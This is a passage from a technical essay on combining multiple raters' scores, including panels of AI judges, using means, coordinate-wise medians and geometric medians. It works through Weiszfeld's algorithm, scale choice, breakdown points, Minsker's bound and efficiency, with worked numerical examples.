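Three sets of answers tie for the best consistent result. They are the three raters' own answers, so the panel still needs a tie-breaking rule. The verdict on one question now also depends on the answers to the others, which makes it harder to explain and gives raters more room for manipulation. With many connected questions, finding the best set can also take a lot of computation. One shortcut is to choose only among the sets that raters submitted, which are all consistent, but here that leaves the same tie.

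Duddy and Piggins object that this method counts some disagreements twice. Raters 1 and 2 differ on whether the reply complies, and their disagreement on "both" follows from that. If we instead count the smallest number of logically coherent changes that turn one set of answers into another, the total is 2 for "yes, yes, yes" and 3 for each of the other two. Changing the distance in this way breaks the tie and gives the same result as when the panel answers only the first two questions.

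We could also require more than a simple majority. With $k$ questions, a threshold above $(k-1)/k$ of the raters guarantees that the accepted answers don't contradict each other. For three questions this means more than two thirds, so a panel of three must be unanimous. Our panel isn't unanimous on any question, so this rule would return no answers.

Giving one senior rater the last word always produces a consistent result, but it treats raters unequally. Discussion may also help, by making it possible to line the raters up so that, on every question, all those who say yes are at one end. If the number of raters is odd, the majority's answers are then the same as the middle rater's, and so they are consistent. But raters who have persuaded each other no longer provide independent opinions.

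### Jumps on coarse scales

On a yes/no question, one changed vote can move the median across the whole scale. Scales with a few steps have a milder form of this problem. Suppose five raters score an answer 2, 2, 2, 3 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. The median is 2 and the mean is 2.4. If one of the 2s becomes a 3, the median rises by a quarter of the scale, to 3, while the mean rises only to 2.6. If one of the 3s becomes a 4 instead, the median doesn't move.

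Most small changes in a rating therefore leave the median the same, but a few move it by the full amount. The median also produces many ties, which is a drawback for anyone who wants to rank answers. With three raters on this scale, it can take only 5 values, while the mean can take 13.

Finer scales don't help when the raters form two camps. Suppose 21 raters score an answer on two attributes, each from 0 to 10. Ten give it (8,4), ten give it (4,8), and one gives it (0,0). The eleventh of the 21 sorted scores is 4 on each attribute, so the coordinate-wise median is (4,4). If the last rater switches to (10,10), it jumps to (8,8). The mean moves only from about (5.7,5.7) to (6.2,6.2), and the geometric median from about (5.9,5.9) to (6.1,6.1).

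Before the switch, the total straight-line distance from (4,4) is about 32% above the minimum. As the camps grow, this excess approaches 41%, the limit for fixed axes. Song also uses two large equal groups and a distant outlier to find the worst case for random axes.

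## Computing the geometric median

The raters' pulls balance at the mean if each pull grows with distance, and at the geometric median if every rater pulls with the same force at any distance. The force is the same for the geometric median because a tiny step $\varepsilon$ straight towards a rater always shortens the distance to that rater by $\varepsilon$. A step at an angle shortens it by $\varepsilon$ times the cosine of the angle.

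To find the total effect, draw an arrow of length one from the candidate centre $c$ towards each rater $x_i$ and add up the arrows. The total distance falls fastest in the direction of that sum, and it can't fall any further where the sum is zero:

$$\sum_i \frac{x_i - c}{\|x_i - c\|} = 0$$

Here $\|x_i - c\|$ is the straight-line distance. In the five-rater example, the arrow from (6.69,6.69) towards the rater at (0,0) is about (−0.71,−0.71), and the other four arrows add up to (0.71,0.71). Only directions enter the sum, so if that rater had given (3,3) instead, which lies in the same direction, the geometric median would be the same, while the mean would rise from 5.6 to 6.2 on each attribute. For the same reason, a distant rater can move the geometric median only a limited distance.

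The condition changes slightly when the centre is at a rater's own point, since there is no direction from a point to itself. Moving the centre $\varepsilon$ away in any direction adds $\varepsilon$ to that rater's distance. The centre therefore stays there unless the other raters' arrows add up to a length of more than one. If several raters gave identical scores, that threshold rises from one to the number of raters at the point. So when at least half the raters agree exactly, their point is the geometric median. *Weiszfeld's Method* (Beck and Sabach, 2014) traces both conditions to a theorem that Sturm proved in 1884.

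Suppose we keep the original fifth rater at (7,7) and add a sixth at (0,0). At (7,7), the arrows to the four raters in the cross cancel, leaving only the arrow to the sixth rater, which has length one. A single rater at a point keeps the median there if the other raters' arrows sum to a length of at most one, so the geometric median is exactly (7,7). A seventh rater at (0,0) would raise that length to two and move the median away from (7,7).

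### Strings, triangles and diagonals

The French mathematician Pierre Varignon (1654–1722) devised a machine that finds this balance for two scores. As Morrison describes it, you drill a hole in a board at each point, pass a string through each hole, hang equal weights from the strings under the board and knot the upper ends together. Each string pulls the knot with the force of its weight, however far the knot is from the hole, so (ignoring friction) the knot settles at the geometric median. The weights hang lowest when the length of string on the board, which is the total distance from the knot to the points, is smallest. Doubling a weight counts that rater twice. If ideal springs replaced the strings, the pull would grow with distance and the knot would settle at the mean.

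With three raters, the balance requires three arrows of equal length to add up to zero. The arrows must form an equilateral triangle when laid end to end, so the geometric median is the point from which the three raters appear 120 degrees apart.

If three raters' ratings form a triangle with an angle of 120 degrees or more, the geometric median is the rating at that corner. Arrows of length one drawn from a corner with angle $A$ towards the other two ratings add up to an arrow of length $2\cos(A/2)$. This length is at most one when $A$ is at least 120 degrees, so moving away from the corner cannot reduce the total distance to the three ratings. In a panel of three, a rater whose judgement lies roughly between the other two therefore decides the result alone.

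Fermat posed the problem of finding the geometric median of three points in the early seventeenth century, and Torricelli solved it with ruler and compass. He built an equilateral triangle outward on each side of the triangle formed by the points, then drew a circle through the corners of each new triangle. If every angle of the original triangle is below 120 degrees, the three circles meet at the geometric median.

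With four raters and two scores, there are again two cases. If the points form a quadrilateral without dents, the geometric median is where its diagonals cross, because the arrows from there to opposite corners cancel. *The Algebraic Degree of Geometric Optimization Problems* (Bajaj, 1988) credits this result to Fagnano in 1775. For the four raters in the cross, the diagonals meet at (7,7). If the rater at (8,7) changed to (10,7), the diagonals would still meet there, so the median would not move.

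If one of the four points lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, that point is the geometric median. This gives the inner rater a lot of influence, because as long as their point stays inside the triangle, any change in their scores moves the geometric median by the full amount, but moves the mean by only a quarter of it.

### One answer, but no formula

The geometric median is unique unless all the raters lie on one straight line. Suppose two different points both had the smallest total distance, and consider the point halfway between them. A rater's distance to the halfway point is at most the average of their distances to the two points, and strictly less if the rater is off the line through those points. So if even one rater is off that line, the halfway point has a smaller total distance, which contradicts the assumption.

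When all the raters lie on one line, the geometric median is the ordinary median along that line. Raters always lie on one line when there are only two of them, or when each rater gives an answer the same score on both attributes. With an even number of raters, the median can be a range of points, and software may return any of them. For raters at (0,0), (4,4), (6,6) and (7,7), a program that starts at the mean will stay at (4.25,4.25), although most people would report the midpoint (5,5).

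For five or more raters there is no general formula, even with only two scores. Bajaj proved this with raters at (3,0), (1,3), (0,5), (−1,3) and (−3,0). By symmetry the centre is at $(0, y)$ for some $y$, and the balance condition becomes

$$\frac{2(y-3)}{\sqrt{(y-3)^2+1}} + \frac{2y}{\sqrt{y^2+9}} = 1$$

Squaring repeatedly to remove the square roots gives a polynomial equation of degree eight in $y$. Bajaj showed that no combination of addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and roots of any order solves it. The same is true of most equations of degree five. The solution is about 2.81, and a computer can calculate it to any number of digits.

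### Weiszfeld's algorithm

The usual way to approximate the answer comes from rearranging the balance condition. If we treat the distances in it as fixed numbers and solve for $c$, we get a weighted mean of the raters in which each has a weight of one divided by his or her distance. But the distances depend on $c$, so we have to guess, compute and repeat:

1. Start at the mean.
2. Measure the distance $D_i$ from the current centre to each rater.
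3. Give each rater the weight $1/D_i$.
4. Move the centre to the weighted mean of the raters.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the centre barely moves.

In the five-rater example with the fifth rater at (0,0), the mean is (5.6,5.6). The distances from it are 1.46 to (6,7) and (7,6), 2.78 to (8,7) and (7,8), and 7.92 to (0,0). The weights are therefore 0.687, 0.687, 0.360, 0.360 and 0.126, which add up to 2.220. The new helpfulness score is

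$$\frac{0.687 \times (6 + 7) + 0.360 \times (8 + 7) + 0.126 \times 0}{2.220} \approx 6.45$$

and by symmetry the correctness score is the same. Further steps give:

| Step | Centre | Total distance |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (5.60,5.60) | 16.389 |
| 1 | (6.45,6.45) | 13.826 |
| 2 | (6.62,6.62) | 13.678 |
| 3 | (6.67,6.67) | 13.668 |
| 4 | (6.68,6.68) | 13.666 |
| Limit | (6.69,6.69) | 13.666 |

The fifth rater has 20% of the weight in the mean, about 6% in the first step and 2.5% in the limit. The geometric median is thus a weighted mean whose weights depend on the ratings.

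The total distance never rises from one step to the next. Write $F(c)$ for the total distance from the current centre $c$, and $c'$ for the next centre. As a weighted mean, $c'$ minimises the weighted sum of squared distances $\sum_i \|c' - x_i\|^2 / D_i$. At $c$ itself that sum is $\sum_i D_i^2/D_i = F(c)$, so at $c'$ it is at most $F(c)$. For positive numbers $a$ and $b$, $a^2/b \ge 2a - b$, because $(a-b)^2$ is never negative. If we take $a = \|c' - x_i\|$ and $b = D_i$ and add up over the raters, we get

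$$2F(c') - F(c) \;\le\; \sum_i \frac{\|c' - x_i\|^2}{D_i} \;\le\; F(c)$$

and so $F(c') \le F(c)$.

Endre Weiszfeld published the method in 1937, when he was 16. Beck and Sabach report that he only meant to prove Sturm's theorem and did not know the word "algorithm". Others reinvented the method several times. One of them, Harold Kuhn, gave a talk about it in Budapest. Afterward, a man in the audience wrote "VAZSONYI", the name Weiszfeld had since taken, on the blackboard.

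### Landing on a rater

Weiszfeld overlooked that a step can land exactly on a rater's point. The distance to that rater is then zero, so the rater's next weight is one divided by zero. Brimberg, in *Further Notes on Convergence of the Weiszfeld Algorithm*, says that this rarely happens in practice. With ratings, it is most likely at the start, because scores are usually whole numbers and many raters give the same ones. The mean of the original five raters is (7,7), which is also the fifth rater's point, so the algorithm fails on its first step if it starts from the mean.

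In that case the algorithm is stuck, but at the right answer. Suppose two more raters are at (0,0), making seven in all, and the algorithm starts at the coordinate-wise median, as Fritz and Filzmoser's R function *l1median* does by default. The starting point is again (7,7), but the two arrows towards (0,0) add up to a length of two. The single rater at (7,7) can offset a length of only one, so (7,7) is no longer the geometric median.

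Vardi and Zhang (2000), in *The multivariate L1-median and associated data depth*, fixed Weiszfeld's algorithm for the case where it lands on a rater's point. Let $\eta$ be the number of raters at that point, and $r$ the length of the sum of the unit vectors from it towards all the other raters. If $r \le \eta$, the point is the geometric median and the algorithm can stop. Otherwise, it computes Weiszfeld's step from the other raters alone and moves only a fraction $1 - \eta/r$ of the way.

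With the seven raters, $r = 2$ and $\eta = 1$. Weiszfeld's step without the rater at (7,7) leads to (6.66,6.66), and moving only halfway there from (7,7) gives (6.83,6.83). The algorithm then continues as usual to (6.69,6.69), the same answer as with five raters, because the pull of the rater at (7,7) cancels one of the two pulls towards (0,0). Vardi and Zhang proved that the repaired algorithm reaches the geometric median from any starting point.

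Many programs use something simpler. *Geometric Median Matching for Robust k-Subset Selection from Noisy Data* (2025) describes two shortcuts, leaving out the rater whose distance from the current estimate is zero and adding a small constant to the distance. If the algorithm has already reached the right answer, the first shortcut moves it away. Acharya and colleagues use a variant of the second, replacing any distance below a small minimum with that minimum.

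A floor on the distances avoids division by zero but can make the program stop too early. If the floor is a millionth, the rater at (7,7) gets a weight of a million, and the next step moves the centre by only about two millionths. A program that stops when the centre moves less than a hundred-thousandth would then return (7,7) for the seven raters, which is 0.31 too high on each attribute. Vardi and Zhang's test avoids this problem with a few more lines of code.

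You can also rule out a collision by starting from a centre whose total distance is lower than the total at every rater's point. The total never rises, so the centre can't land on a rater's point later. In the five-rater run above, the lowest total at any rater's point is 14.05, at (6,7) and (7,6). The first step brings the total down to 13.83, so no later step can land on a rater's point.

### When to stop, and what it costs

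Fritz and Filzmoser's function has a default tolerance of $10^{-8}$ and allows at most 200 steps. Ratings rarely need that much precision. With a tolerance of 0.01, the five-rater run would stop after five steps, less than 0.01 from the point it converges to.

A small last step doesn't always mean the answer is close. In the five-rater run, each step removes about two thirds of the remaining error. But for the six raters whose geometric median is exactly (7,7), the rater at that point only just balances the pull of the other five, and each step removes a smaller share of the error as the algorithm gets closer. After 100 steps from the mean, it is at about (6.996,6.996), and each step covers only about a hundredth of the remaining distance. An error of 0.004 hardly matters on a ten-point scale, but a program set to run until eight decimals are correct would take a very long time. Applying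 Vardi and Zhang's test to every rater's point before starting is better, because it finds (7,7) at once.

Each step takes time proportional to the number of raters times the number of scores, $Nd$. Acharya and colleagues put the total time at $O(Nd \log(1/\epsilon))$ for a tolerance of $\epsilon$, and say that a typical panel of model judges takes microseconds, which is negligible next to the time needed to run the judges. The logarithm depends on every step removing a fixed share of the error, which didn't happen with the six raters. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated PCA and Low Rank Column-wise Sensing* (2023) states that theory can't give the number of steps in advance, although the algorithm is usually quick. According to *Distributed Statistical Estimation and Rates of Convergence in Normal Approximation* (2017), Vardi and Zhang themselves gave only experimental evidence of speed.

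Nearly any method will do for a panel of raters. *A Comparison of Algorithms for the Multivariate L1-Median* found that a general-purpose minimiser in R clearly beat the specialised algorithms in most situations. For very large datasets, *Geometric Median in Nearly Linear Time* (Cohen, Lee and colleagues, 2016) gives an algorithm whose running time grows almost in proportion to $Nd$ and only logarithmically with the precision required. *Coreset for Robust Geometric Median* (Fang, Huang and Yang, 2025) shows how to replace a large dataset with a small weighted sample that gives nearly the same total distance from every centre, even after dropping a set number of the furthest points.

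These last two guarantees apply to the total distance, not the location of the centre. In the five-rater example, a program guaranteed only to come within 2% of the minimum total distance could return either median.

### The answer depends on the units

Suppose three raters give (0,0), (4,1) and (−4,1). The other two ratings are about 152 degrees apart as seen from (0,0), so the geometric median is (0,0). Dividing the first score by four, as if its scale ran from −1 to 1 instead of −4 to 4, changes the ratings to (0,0), (1,1) and (−1,1). The angle shrinks to 90 degrees, and the geometric median moves to about (0,0.42).

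The second score rose from 0 to 0.42 although nobody changed a rating on it. The coordinate-wise median is (0,1) and the mean is (0,0.67) on either scale.

With the outer two raters at $(a,1)$ and $(-a,1)$, the 120-degree rule gives the geometric median a second score of $1 - a/\sqrt{3}$, which falls to 0 when $a$ reaches $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ and stays there for larger $a$. An analyst can therefore get any second score from 0 to just under 1 by choosing the unit of the first score.

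When $a$ is tiny, differences on the first score hardly count, and the second score approaches its own median, which is 1. When $a$ is large, the first score dominates every distance, and the rater in the middle on the first score also decides the second. Stretching a score therefore keeps the result near that score's own median and gives the rater in the middle on that score more say over the other scores.

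### Choosing the scales

Someone has to decide how many points on one score are worth a point on another. Leaving the scales unchanged is also a decision, because it treats a point on every score as worth the same. After computing the centre on the chosen scales, one converts it back to the original units.

The simplest choice is to give every attribute the same range, for example by dividing each score by the width of its scale. Acharya and colleagues allow each attribute its own range in their general definition, but then assume a single range for all of them. A common range treats the full width of every scale as equally important. In HelpSteer2, for example, a one-point disagreement about verbosity would count as much as one about correctness. A common range also ignores how much of each scale people use. If nearly all safety ratings fall between 3 and 4 while helpfulness ratings run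 from 0 to 4, helpfulness will dominate the distances.

Dividing each score by its typical spread corrects for that. The standard deviation is a poor measure of spread here because outliers inflate it. If the fifth rater gives (0,7), which is far out only on helpfulness, the standard deviation of helpfulness rises from 0.63 to 2.87. After the division, a point of helpfulness then counts for less than a quarter of what it did, so the outlier looks much closer to the others.

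The median absolute deviation, which is the median of the ratings' distances from their own median, is robust to this. In this example it is 1 for helpfulness. For correctness it is 0, because three of the five raters gave exactly 7, so we can't divide by it. Five raters are too few to estimate spread on such coarse rating scales, so it is safer to pool the deviations from many answers and use the same scale factors for all of them. Pooling also stops one rater from altering the scale factors applied to their own ratings.

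Dividing each attribute's ratings by their spread assumes that a disagreement matters in proportion to how rare it is. This makes sense if the spread is mostly noise. But if people disagree about an attribute because they hold different values, dividing by spread gives less weight to the attribute they disagree about most.

Neither of these methods accounts for the fact that two scores may measure nearly the same thing. If a rubric asks about correctness twice and gets the same answer both times, the distance calculation adds the squared difference twice, which has the same effect as stretching correctness by $\sqrt{2}$. Vardi and Zhang suggest measuring distances after transforming the scores with a robust version of the covariance matrix, a table of how much each score varies and how much each pair of scores varies together. The centre should then no longer depend on the units, or on whether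 the rubric asks for two scores or for their sum and difference. This requires more estimation, since five scores need 15 numbers, which again have to come from many answers. The transformation also assumes that an unusual combination of scores is further from the centre than a common one. If helpfulness and correctness usually rise together, someone who finds an answer correct but useless will count as more of an outlier than under the ordinary distance.

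The last option is to set the weights deliberately, for example by deciding that one point of safety matters as much as three points of verbosity and multiplying the safety scores by three. This makes the value judgement explicit, so people can argue with it. It assumes that the ratio is the same everywhere on the scale, so that going from 0 to 1 on safety matters as much as going from 3 to 4. A large weight on safety gives raters whose safety scores are in the middle more influence over the other scores, but it doesn't favour raters who give high safety scores. Whoever picks the weights should do so before seeing the ratings, because otherwise they could choose weights that produce the result they want.

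## How many bad raters each centre withstands, and how far it moves

A centre breaks down when bad raters can push it as far as they like. "Bad" means only that we assume nothing about what these raters report, so it covers a parser failure, a liar and a sincere dissenter alike. To define the breakdown point formally, let $T(X)$ be the centre of a panel $X$ of $N$ raters, and let $Y$ stand for any panel that differs from $X$ in at most $m$ raters. The breakdown point is the smallest $m/N$ for which

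$$\sup_Y \|T(X) - T(Y)\| = \infty$$

which means that no distance is out of the bad raters' reach.

*Breakdown and groups* (Davies and Gather, 2005) traces the breakdown point to Frank Hampel's 1968 dissertation. Davies and Gather argue that comparing breakdown points is useful only among rules that move with the data. A rule that returns (5,5) whatever the raters report never breaks down, but it is useless because it ignores the ratings. The mean and both medians do move with the data. If every rater adds 10 to a score, the centre rises by 10 on that score. Statisticians call this translation equivariance.

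### One rater for the mean, half the raters for the medians

On a scale without limits, a single rater can move the mean any distance, so the mean's breakdown point is $1/N$.

Replacing the square with a smaller power doesn't help if the power is still above one. Konen and Paindaveine prove in *On the robustness of spatial quantiles* that a single rater can move any centre that minimises the sum of distances raised to such a power arbitrarily far. With power $p$, a rater at distance $D$ pulls in proportion to $D^{p-1}$. If $p = 1.1$, the pull grows slowly but without limit, so a rater who goes far enough outweighs everybody else.

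For the coordinate-wise median, suppose fewer than half the raters are bad. If the median of some score were above every good rater's score, more than half the ratings would be below it, which is impossible for a median. It can't be below all of them, for the same reason. So the median of each score stays within the range of the good raters' scores.

The geometric median can't be very far from the good raters if they outnumber the bad ones. From a very distant point, the good raters all lie in nearly the same direction, so arrows of length one pointing towards them add up to an arrow whose length is nearly the number of good raters. The bad raters' arrows add up to a length of at most the number of bad raters, which is smaller, so the two sums can't cancel as they must at the geometric median.

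Half the raters can move both medians as far as they like by all reporting the same remote point. When at least half the raters report the same point, that point is a geometric median, and with an odd panel it is also the coordinate-wise median. With an even panel split in half, the coordinate-wise median of each score is halfway to the remote point, so the bad raters can still move it any distance. Always taking the lower middle score doesn't prevent this, because the bad raters can report very low scores instead of very high ones.

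*Breakdown Points of Affine Equivariant Estimators of Multivariate Location and Covariance Matrices* (Lopuhaä and Rousseeuw, 1991) showed that no translation-equivariant centre can withstand bad scores from half the raters. Suppose five of ten raters keep their scores, and the other five copy those scores with a million added to each number. This is panel A. Subtracting a million from every score in it gives panel B. Each panel contains five of the original score vectors, so either could be the original panel with five bad raters. A translation-equivariant centre shifts by the same amount as the scores, so the centres of A and B are a million apart on every score, and at least one of them is half a million or more from the original centre. Any larger number could replace the million, so five bad raters out of ten can move any such centre arbitrarily far. Beyond half, it becomes impossible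 to distinguish the good part of the sample from the bad, as *Least Median of Squares Regression* (Rousseeuw, 1984) explains.

Both medians therefore have a breakdown point of $\lceil N/2 \rceil / N$, where the brackets mean rounding up. The table also gives the chance that a panel contains enough bad raters to break each centre, if each rater independently has a 10% chance of being bad.

| Raters | Needed to break the mean | Chance | Needed to break either median | Chance |
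|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 27% | 2 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 1 | 34% | 2 | 5.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 41% | 3 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 1 | 65% | 5 | 0.2% |

Adding raters makes the mean easier to break, because one bad rater is enough and a larger group is more likely to include one. Going from three raters to four also makes both medians easier to break, because two bad raters are enough in either case and a group of four is more likely to include two.

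If raters have different weights, the limit depends on the bad raters' share of the total weight. One rater with half the total weight can break either median. Skipped questions also lower the number of bad raters a median can withstand. If only three of five raters scored correctness, two bad raters among those three can break its median.

### Not breaking is weaker than not moving

If the fifth rater in the five-rater example changes their scores from (0,0) to (−1000,−1000), the mean moves from (5.6,5.6) to about (−194,−194). The coordinate-wise median stays at (7,7) because the rater is still the lowest on each score. The geometric median stays at (6.69,6.69) because the rater's point still lies in the same direction from it.

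Changing the direction of the bad rating does move the geometric median. If the rater reports (−1000,7), the median moves to (6.42,7), which is 0.58 from (7,7), compared with 0.44 before. The raters at (6,7) and (8,7) now pull in opposite directions and cancel, so only the other two counter the bad rater's pull.

Two bad raters do more damage. If the fifth rater returns to (7,7) and the raters at (8,7) and (7,8) both switch to (−1000,−1000), the mean moves to (−396,−396), the coordinate-wise median to (6,6) and the geometric median to (6.21,6.21). Two bad raters out of five can't move either median arbitrarily far, but both medians are now more than a point from the (7,7) that all three centres gave before. If the raters at (6,7) and (7,6) had switched instead, both medians would have stayed at exactly (7,7).

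How far the medians move depends on how closely the good raters agree. In the earlier example with two camps of ten, a single rater moved the coordinate-wise median from (4,4) to (8,8). If the camps had been a million points apart, one rater could have moved the median about a million points, and the median's breakdown point would still have been just over one half.

### Minsker's bound

To say how far the geometric median can move, we need to know how close together the good raters are. Suppose that a share $1-a$ of the raters, where $a$ is less than one half, lies within a distance $r$ of some point $p$. The other raters can be anywhere. Minsker (2015), in *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces*, proved that the geometric median is then within

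$$\frac{1-a}{\sqrt{1-2a}}\; r$$

of $p$.

The proof makes the argument about distant candidates exact. Let $c$ be a candidate at distance $Cr$ from $p$, with $C$ above 1. Seen from $c$, the circle of radius $r$ around $p$ (a ball, if there are more than two scores) fills a cone. The angle between the cone's axis and its edge has a sine of $1/C$. Every good rater is inside the cone, so each one's arrow has a component of at least $\sqrt{1-1/C^2}$ towards $p$. The bad raters can at worst all pull directly away from $p$. Moving $c$ towards $p$ therefore shortens the total distance whenever

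$$(1-a)\sqrt{1-\frac{1}{C^2}} > a$$

Solving for $C$ gives $C > (1-a)/\sqrt{1-2a}$, so no candidate that far out can be the geometric median. El-Mhamdi and colleagues derive the same radius in the same way, with the good raters' geometric median as $p$.

| Share of bad raters, $a$ | Distance from $p$, at most |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.03 $r$ |
| 0.3 | 1.11 $r$ |
| 0.4 | 1.34 $r$ |
| 0.45 | 1.74 $r$ |
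| 0.49 | 3.61 $r$ |

The bound stays close to $r$ until about a third of the raters are bad, and then rises steeply. In the five-rater example, the good raters are all within 1 of (7,7), so $r = 1$. With one bad rater the bound is 1.03, and the larger of the two shifts above was 0.58. With two bad raters the bound is 1.34, and the geometric median moved by 1.12. Acharya and colleagues call Minsker's constant sharp, meaning that some arrangement of raters reaches it, but in most arrangements the geometric median moves less than the bound allows.

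Even with no bad raters, the bound is $r$. It doesn't account for good raters' errors partly cancelling, so it doesn't improve as the panel grows.

Minsker notes that for a single score, the constant is 1 for any share of bad raters up to half. If most raters are within $r$ of $p$, each coordinate of the coordinate-wise median is within $r$ of that coordinate of $p$. With two scores, the coordinate-wise median is therefore at most $\sqrt{2}\,r$, or about $1.41\,r$, from $p$, and it reached this limit in the example with two bad raters. The geometric median has the better guarantee until about 41% of the raters are bad, after which the coordinate-wise median has the better guarantee up to half. With $d$ scores, the coordinate-wise limit is $\sqrt{d}\,r$, so its guarantee weakens as the number of scores grows.

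Nobody who combines ratings knows $p$, the score vector that the answer deserves. But the bound also implies that if the geometric median is more than 1.34 points from $p$, then more than 40% of the raters are more than one point from $p$. So someone who is confident that most raters are roughly right can be nearly as confident in the geometric median.

Minsker bounds the probability that the geometric median is far off. If each of 20 raters independently has a 10% chance of being off by more than one point, in any direction and by any amount, the geometric median has at most a 0.3% chance of being off by more than 1.3 points. Errors in panels of language models usually aren't independent. Acharya and colleagues put the typical correlation between judges' outputs at 0.3 to 0.7. If one flaw in the instructions misleads 12 of the 20 judges at once, no median will correct the error.

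### Scales with ends

Strictly speaking, no centre can break down on a bounded rating scale. If ratings run from 1 to 5, nobody can report −1000, so bad raters can't move the mean, or any other centre, arbitrarily far.

One rater in ten can shift the mean on this scale by at most $(5-1)/10 = 0.4$ points, by changing a rating from one end to the other. With five scores, the rater can shift each mean by 0.4, which moves the centre a straight-line distance of about 0.89. In general, a share $a$ of the raters can move the mean of a score by at most $a$ times the width of the scale.

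Acharya and colleagues prove that the bias of a panel's mean can be arbitrarily large if there is any chance of a bad judge. Bias that large requires scores outside the scale, such as a judge model writing 500 when the maximum is 5. Such scores do occur, but the program that reads them can reject them, and then the result no longer applies.

On a scale with ends, the medians aren't always safer. Suppose that an answer deserves a 4, every good rater in a panel of ten gives it a 4, and every bad rater gives it a 1:

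| Bad raters | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 1 |

Once bad raters are the majority, they can set the median anywhere on the scale, while the good ratings still affect the mean. The median also does worse than the mean when good raters are split almost evenly between the two ends of the scale, since one changed rating can then move it from one end to the other.

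Whether a shift of 0.4 matters depends on how much noise there is and on whether the same rater causes the shift each time. If good raters' scores for an answer have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of ten ratings has a standard error of about 0.32, so the effect of one bad rating on one answer is hard to distinguish from chance. But suppose the same ten raters score 1,000 answers from each of two AI systems, and one rater always marks one system down by four points. The noise in each system's average falls to about 0.01, but the shift of 0.4 remains. That is enough to reverse the ranking of two systems that are 0.3 apart, and collecting more answers won't correct it.

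Some score vectors have no upper or lower limit. When an analyst fits a rater's weights to pairwise choices by logistic regression, a rater whose choices fit some set of weights perfectly gets infinite weights, because doubling the weights always makes the observed choices more probable. This will usually happen with thousands of features and a few dozen choices. Analysts prevent it by penalising or capping large weights, and the penalty or cap then determines how far one rater can pull the mean. An honest rater who is perfectly consistent may have the largest vector in the panel.

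### Errors scattered over scores

The breakdown point counts whole raters, which is appropriate when a rater is careless or hostile on every score. Other errors affect only one score. A rater might read the verbosity scale backwards but judge correctness carefully, or a form might lose one field.

*Propagation of Outliers in Multivariate Data* (Alqallaf, Van Aelst and colleagues, 2009) compares two patterns of error. If whole raters go wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, a share $1-\varepsilon$ of them are error-free, however many scores each one gives. If each of a rater's $d$ scores goes wrong independently with probability $\varepsilon$, the error-free share falls to $(1-\varepsilon)^d$. With ten scores and an error rate of 10%, that is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, so about 65% of raters have at least one error. At this rate, seven scores are enough to make error-free raters a minority.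 At 5% it takes 14 scores, and at 1% it takes 69.

This hardly affects the coordinate-wise median. It is computed one column at a time, and on average 90% of each column is correct. In a panel of ten, the chance that at least half of a given column is wrong is about 0.16%.

Alqallaf and colleagues tested several centres on 100 artificial observations of 15 scores each. They gave each score a 15% chance of having a constant $t$ added, so more than 90% of the observations contained an error, and raised $t$ from 0 to 100. The coordinate-wise median hardly moved. The mean's error grew with $t$, and so did the errors of three robust methods that can withstand nearly half the observations being entirely bad. These methods are affine equivariant, meaning that stretching or recombining the scores changes the result in the same way. Alqallaf and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, scattered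 errors can break any affine-equivariant method when they affect about 7% of the scores if each observation has ten scores, or 1% if it has 100.

That theorem doesn't cover the geometric median, which depends on the units. Minsker's bound doesn't help either, because it requires more than half the raters to be near one point. The geometric median therefore has no guarantee here, but it may still stay near the truth. Suppose the panel is very large and every wrong score is too high by the same huge amount. Raters with errors on different scores pull at right angles to each other, so their combined pull is weaker than if they all pulled in the same direction. With ten scores and an error rate of 10%, the 65% of raters with errors pull only as hard as 25% of the panel would in a single direction, so the 35% without errors are enough to hold the centre near the truth.

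With 15 scores and a 15% error rate, as in the simulation, only 9% of the raters have no errors, and the others together pull as hard as 36% of the panel. The error-free raters are too few to hold the geometric median in place, so its error grows to about $0.11t$ on each score, compared with $0.15t$ for the mean.

Acharya and colleagues give an example that favours the geometric median. A judge reports (0,5) when the truth is (2.5,2.5). They argue that because both numbers are on the scale, neither stands out when the coordinate-wise median treats each score separately, although the point as a whole is far from the truth. If three other judges report (2,2), (2.5,2.5) and (3,3), the geometric median stays at exactly (2.5,2.5) and the coordinate-wise median moves slightly, to (2.25,2.75). The coordinate-wise median can resist an outlier without identifying it, because one bad rater shifts the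 middle of each ranked list of scores by only half a place.

For data with both kinds of error, Alqallaf and colleagues suggest applying a joint method to a few columns at a time and combining the results. Larger groups of columns give more protection against raters who are bad across all columns, but less against scattered errors. For ratings, this could mean one geometric median for style scores and another for factual quality scores.

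### The price when everyone is honest

If there are no bad raters and each rating is the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error, the mean is the most precise centre. For a single score rated by a large panel, the median has $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the mean's efficiency, a standard result that *The Asymptotics of Wide Remedians* (2024) restates. So the median of 100 ratings is about as precise as the mean of 64. The median's efficiency is higher in small panels, at about 74% for three raters and 70% for five.

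The coordinate-wise median treats each score separately, so its efficiency is 64% however many scores there are. For the geometric median, if the errors on all the scores are independent and equally large, the efficiency in a large panel is

$$\frac{(\text{average distance of the raters from the truth})^2}{\text{average squared distance}}$$

| Number of scores | Coordinate-wise median | Geometric median |
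|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 64% | 79% |
| 3 | 64% | 85% |
| 5 | 64% | 91% |
| 10 | 64% | 95% |

The ratio is 1 when all the raters are equally far from the truth. They nearly are when each gives many independent scores, because a rater's larger and smaller errors tend to average out. Weiszfeld's algorithm then gives the raters nearly equal weights, so the geometric median is close to the mean.

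The gain is smaller when scores are correlated. *The spatial distribution in infinite dimensional spaces and related quantiles and depths* (2014) computes the efficiency for random curves described by 200 numbers. The efficiency falls from 92% to 72% as the curves become smoother and neighbouring numbers become more alike. Rating scores are often correlated, because a rater who likes an answer tends to score it higher on everything. If each rater gives the same number on every score, the geometric median's efficiency falls back to 64%.

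The mean's advantage also disappears quickly when some raters are merely less accurate than others, without being malicious or biased. If one rater in ten makes errors typically three times as large as the others', the mean and the median of a single score are about equally precise.

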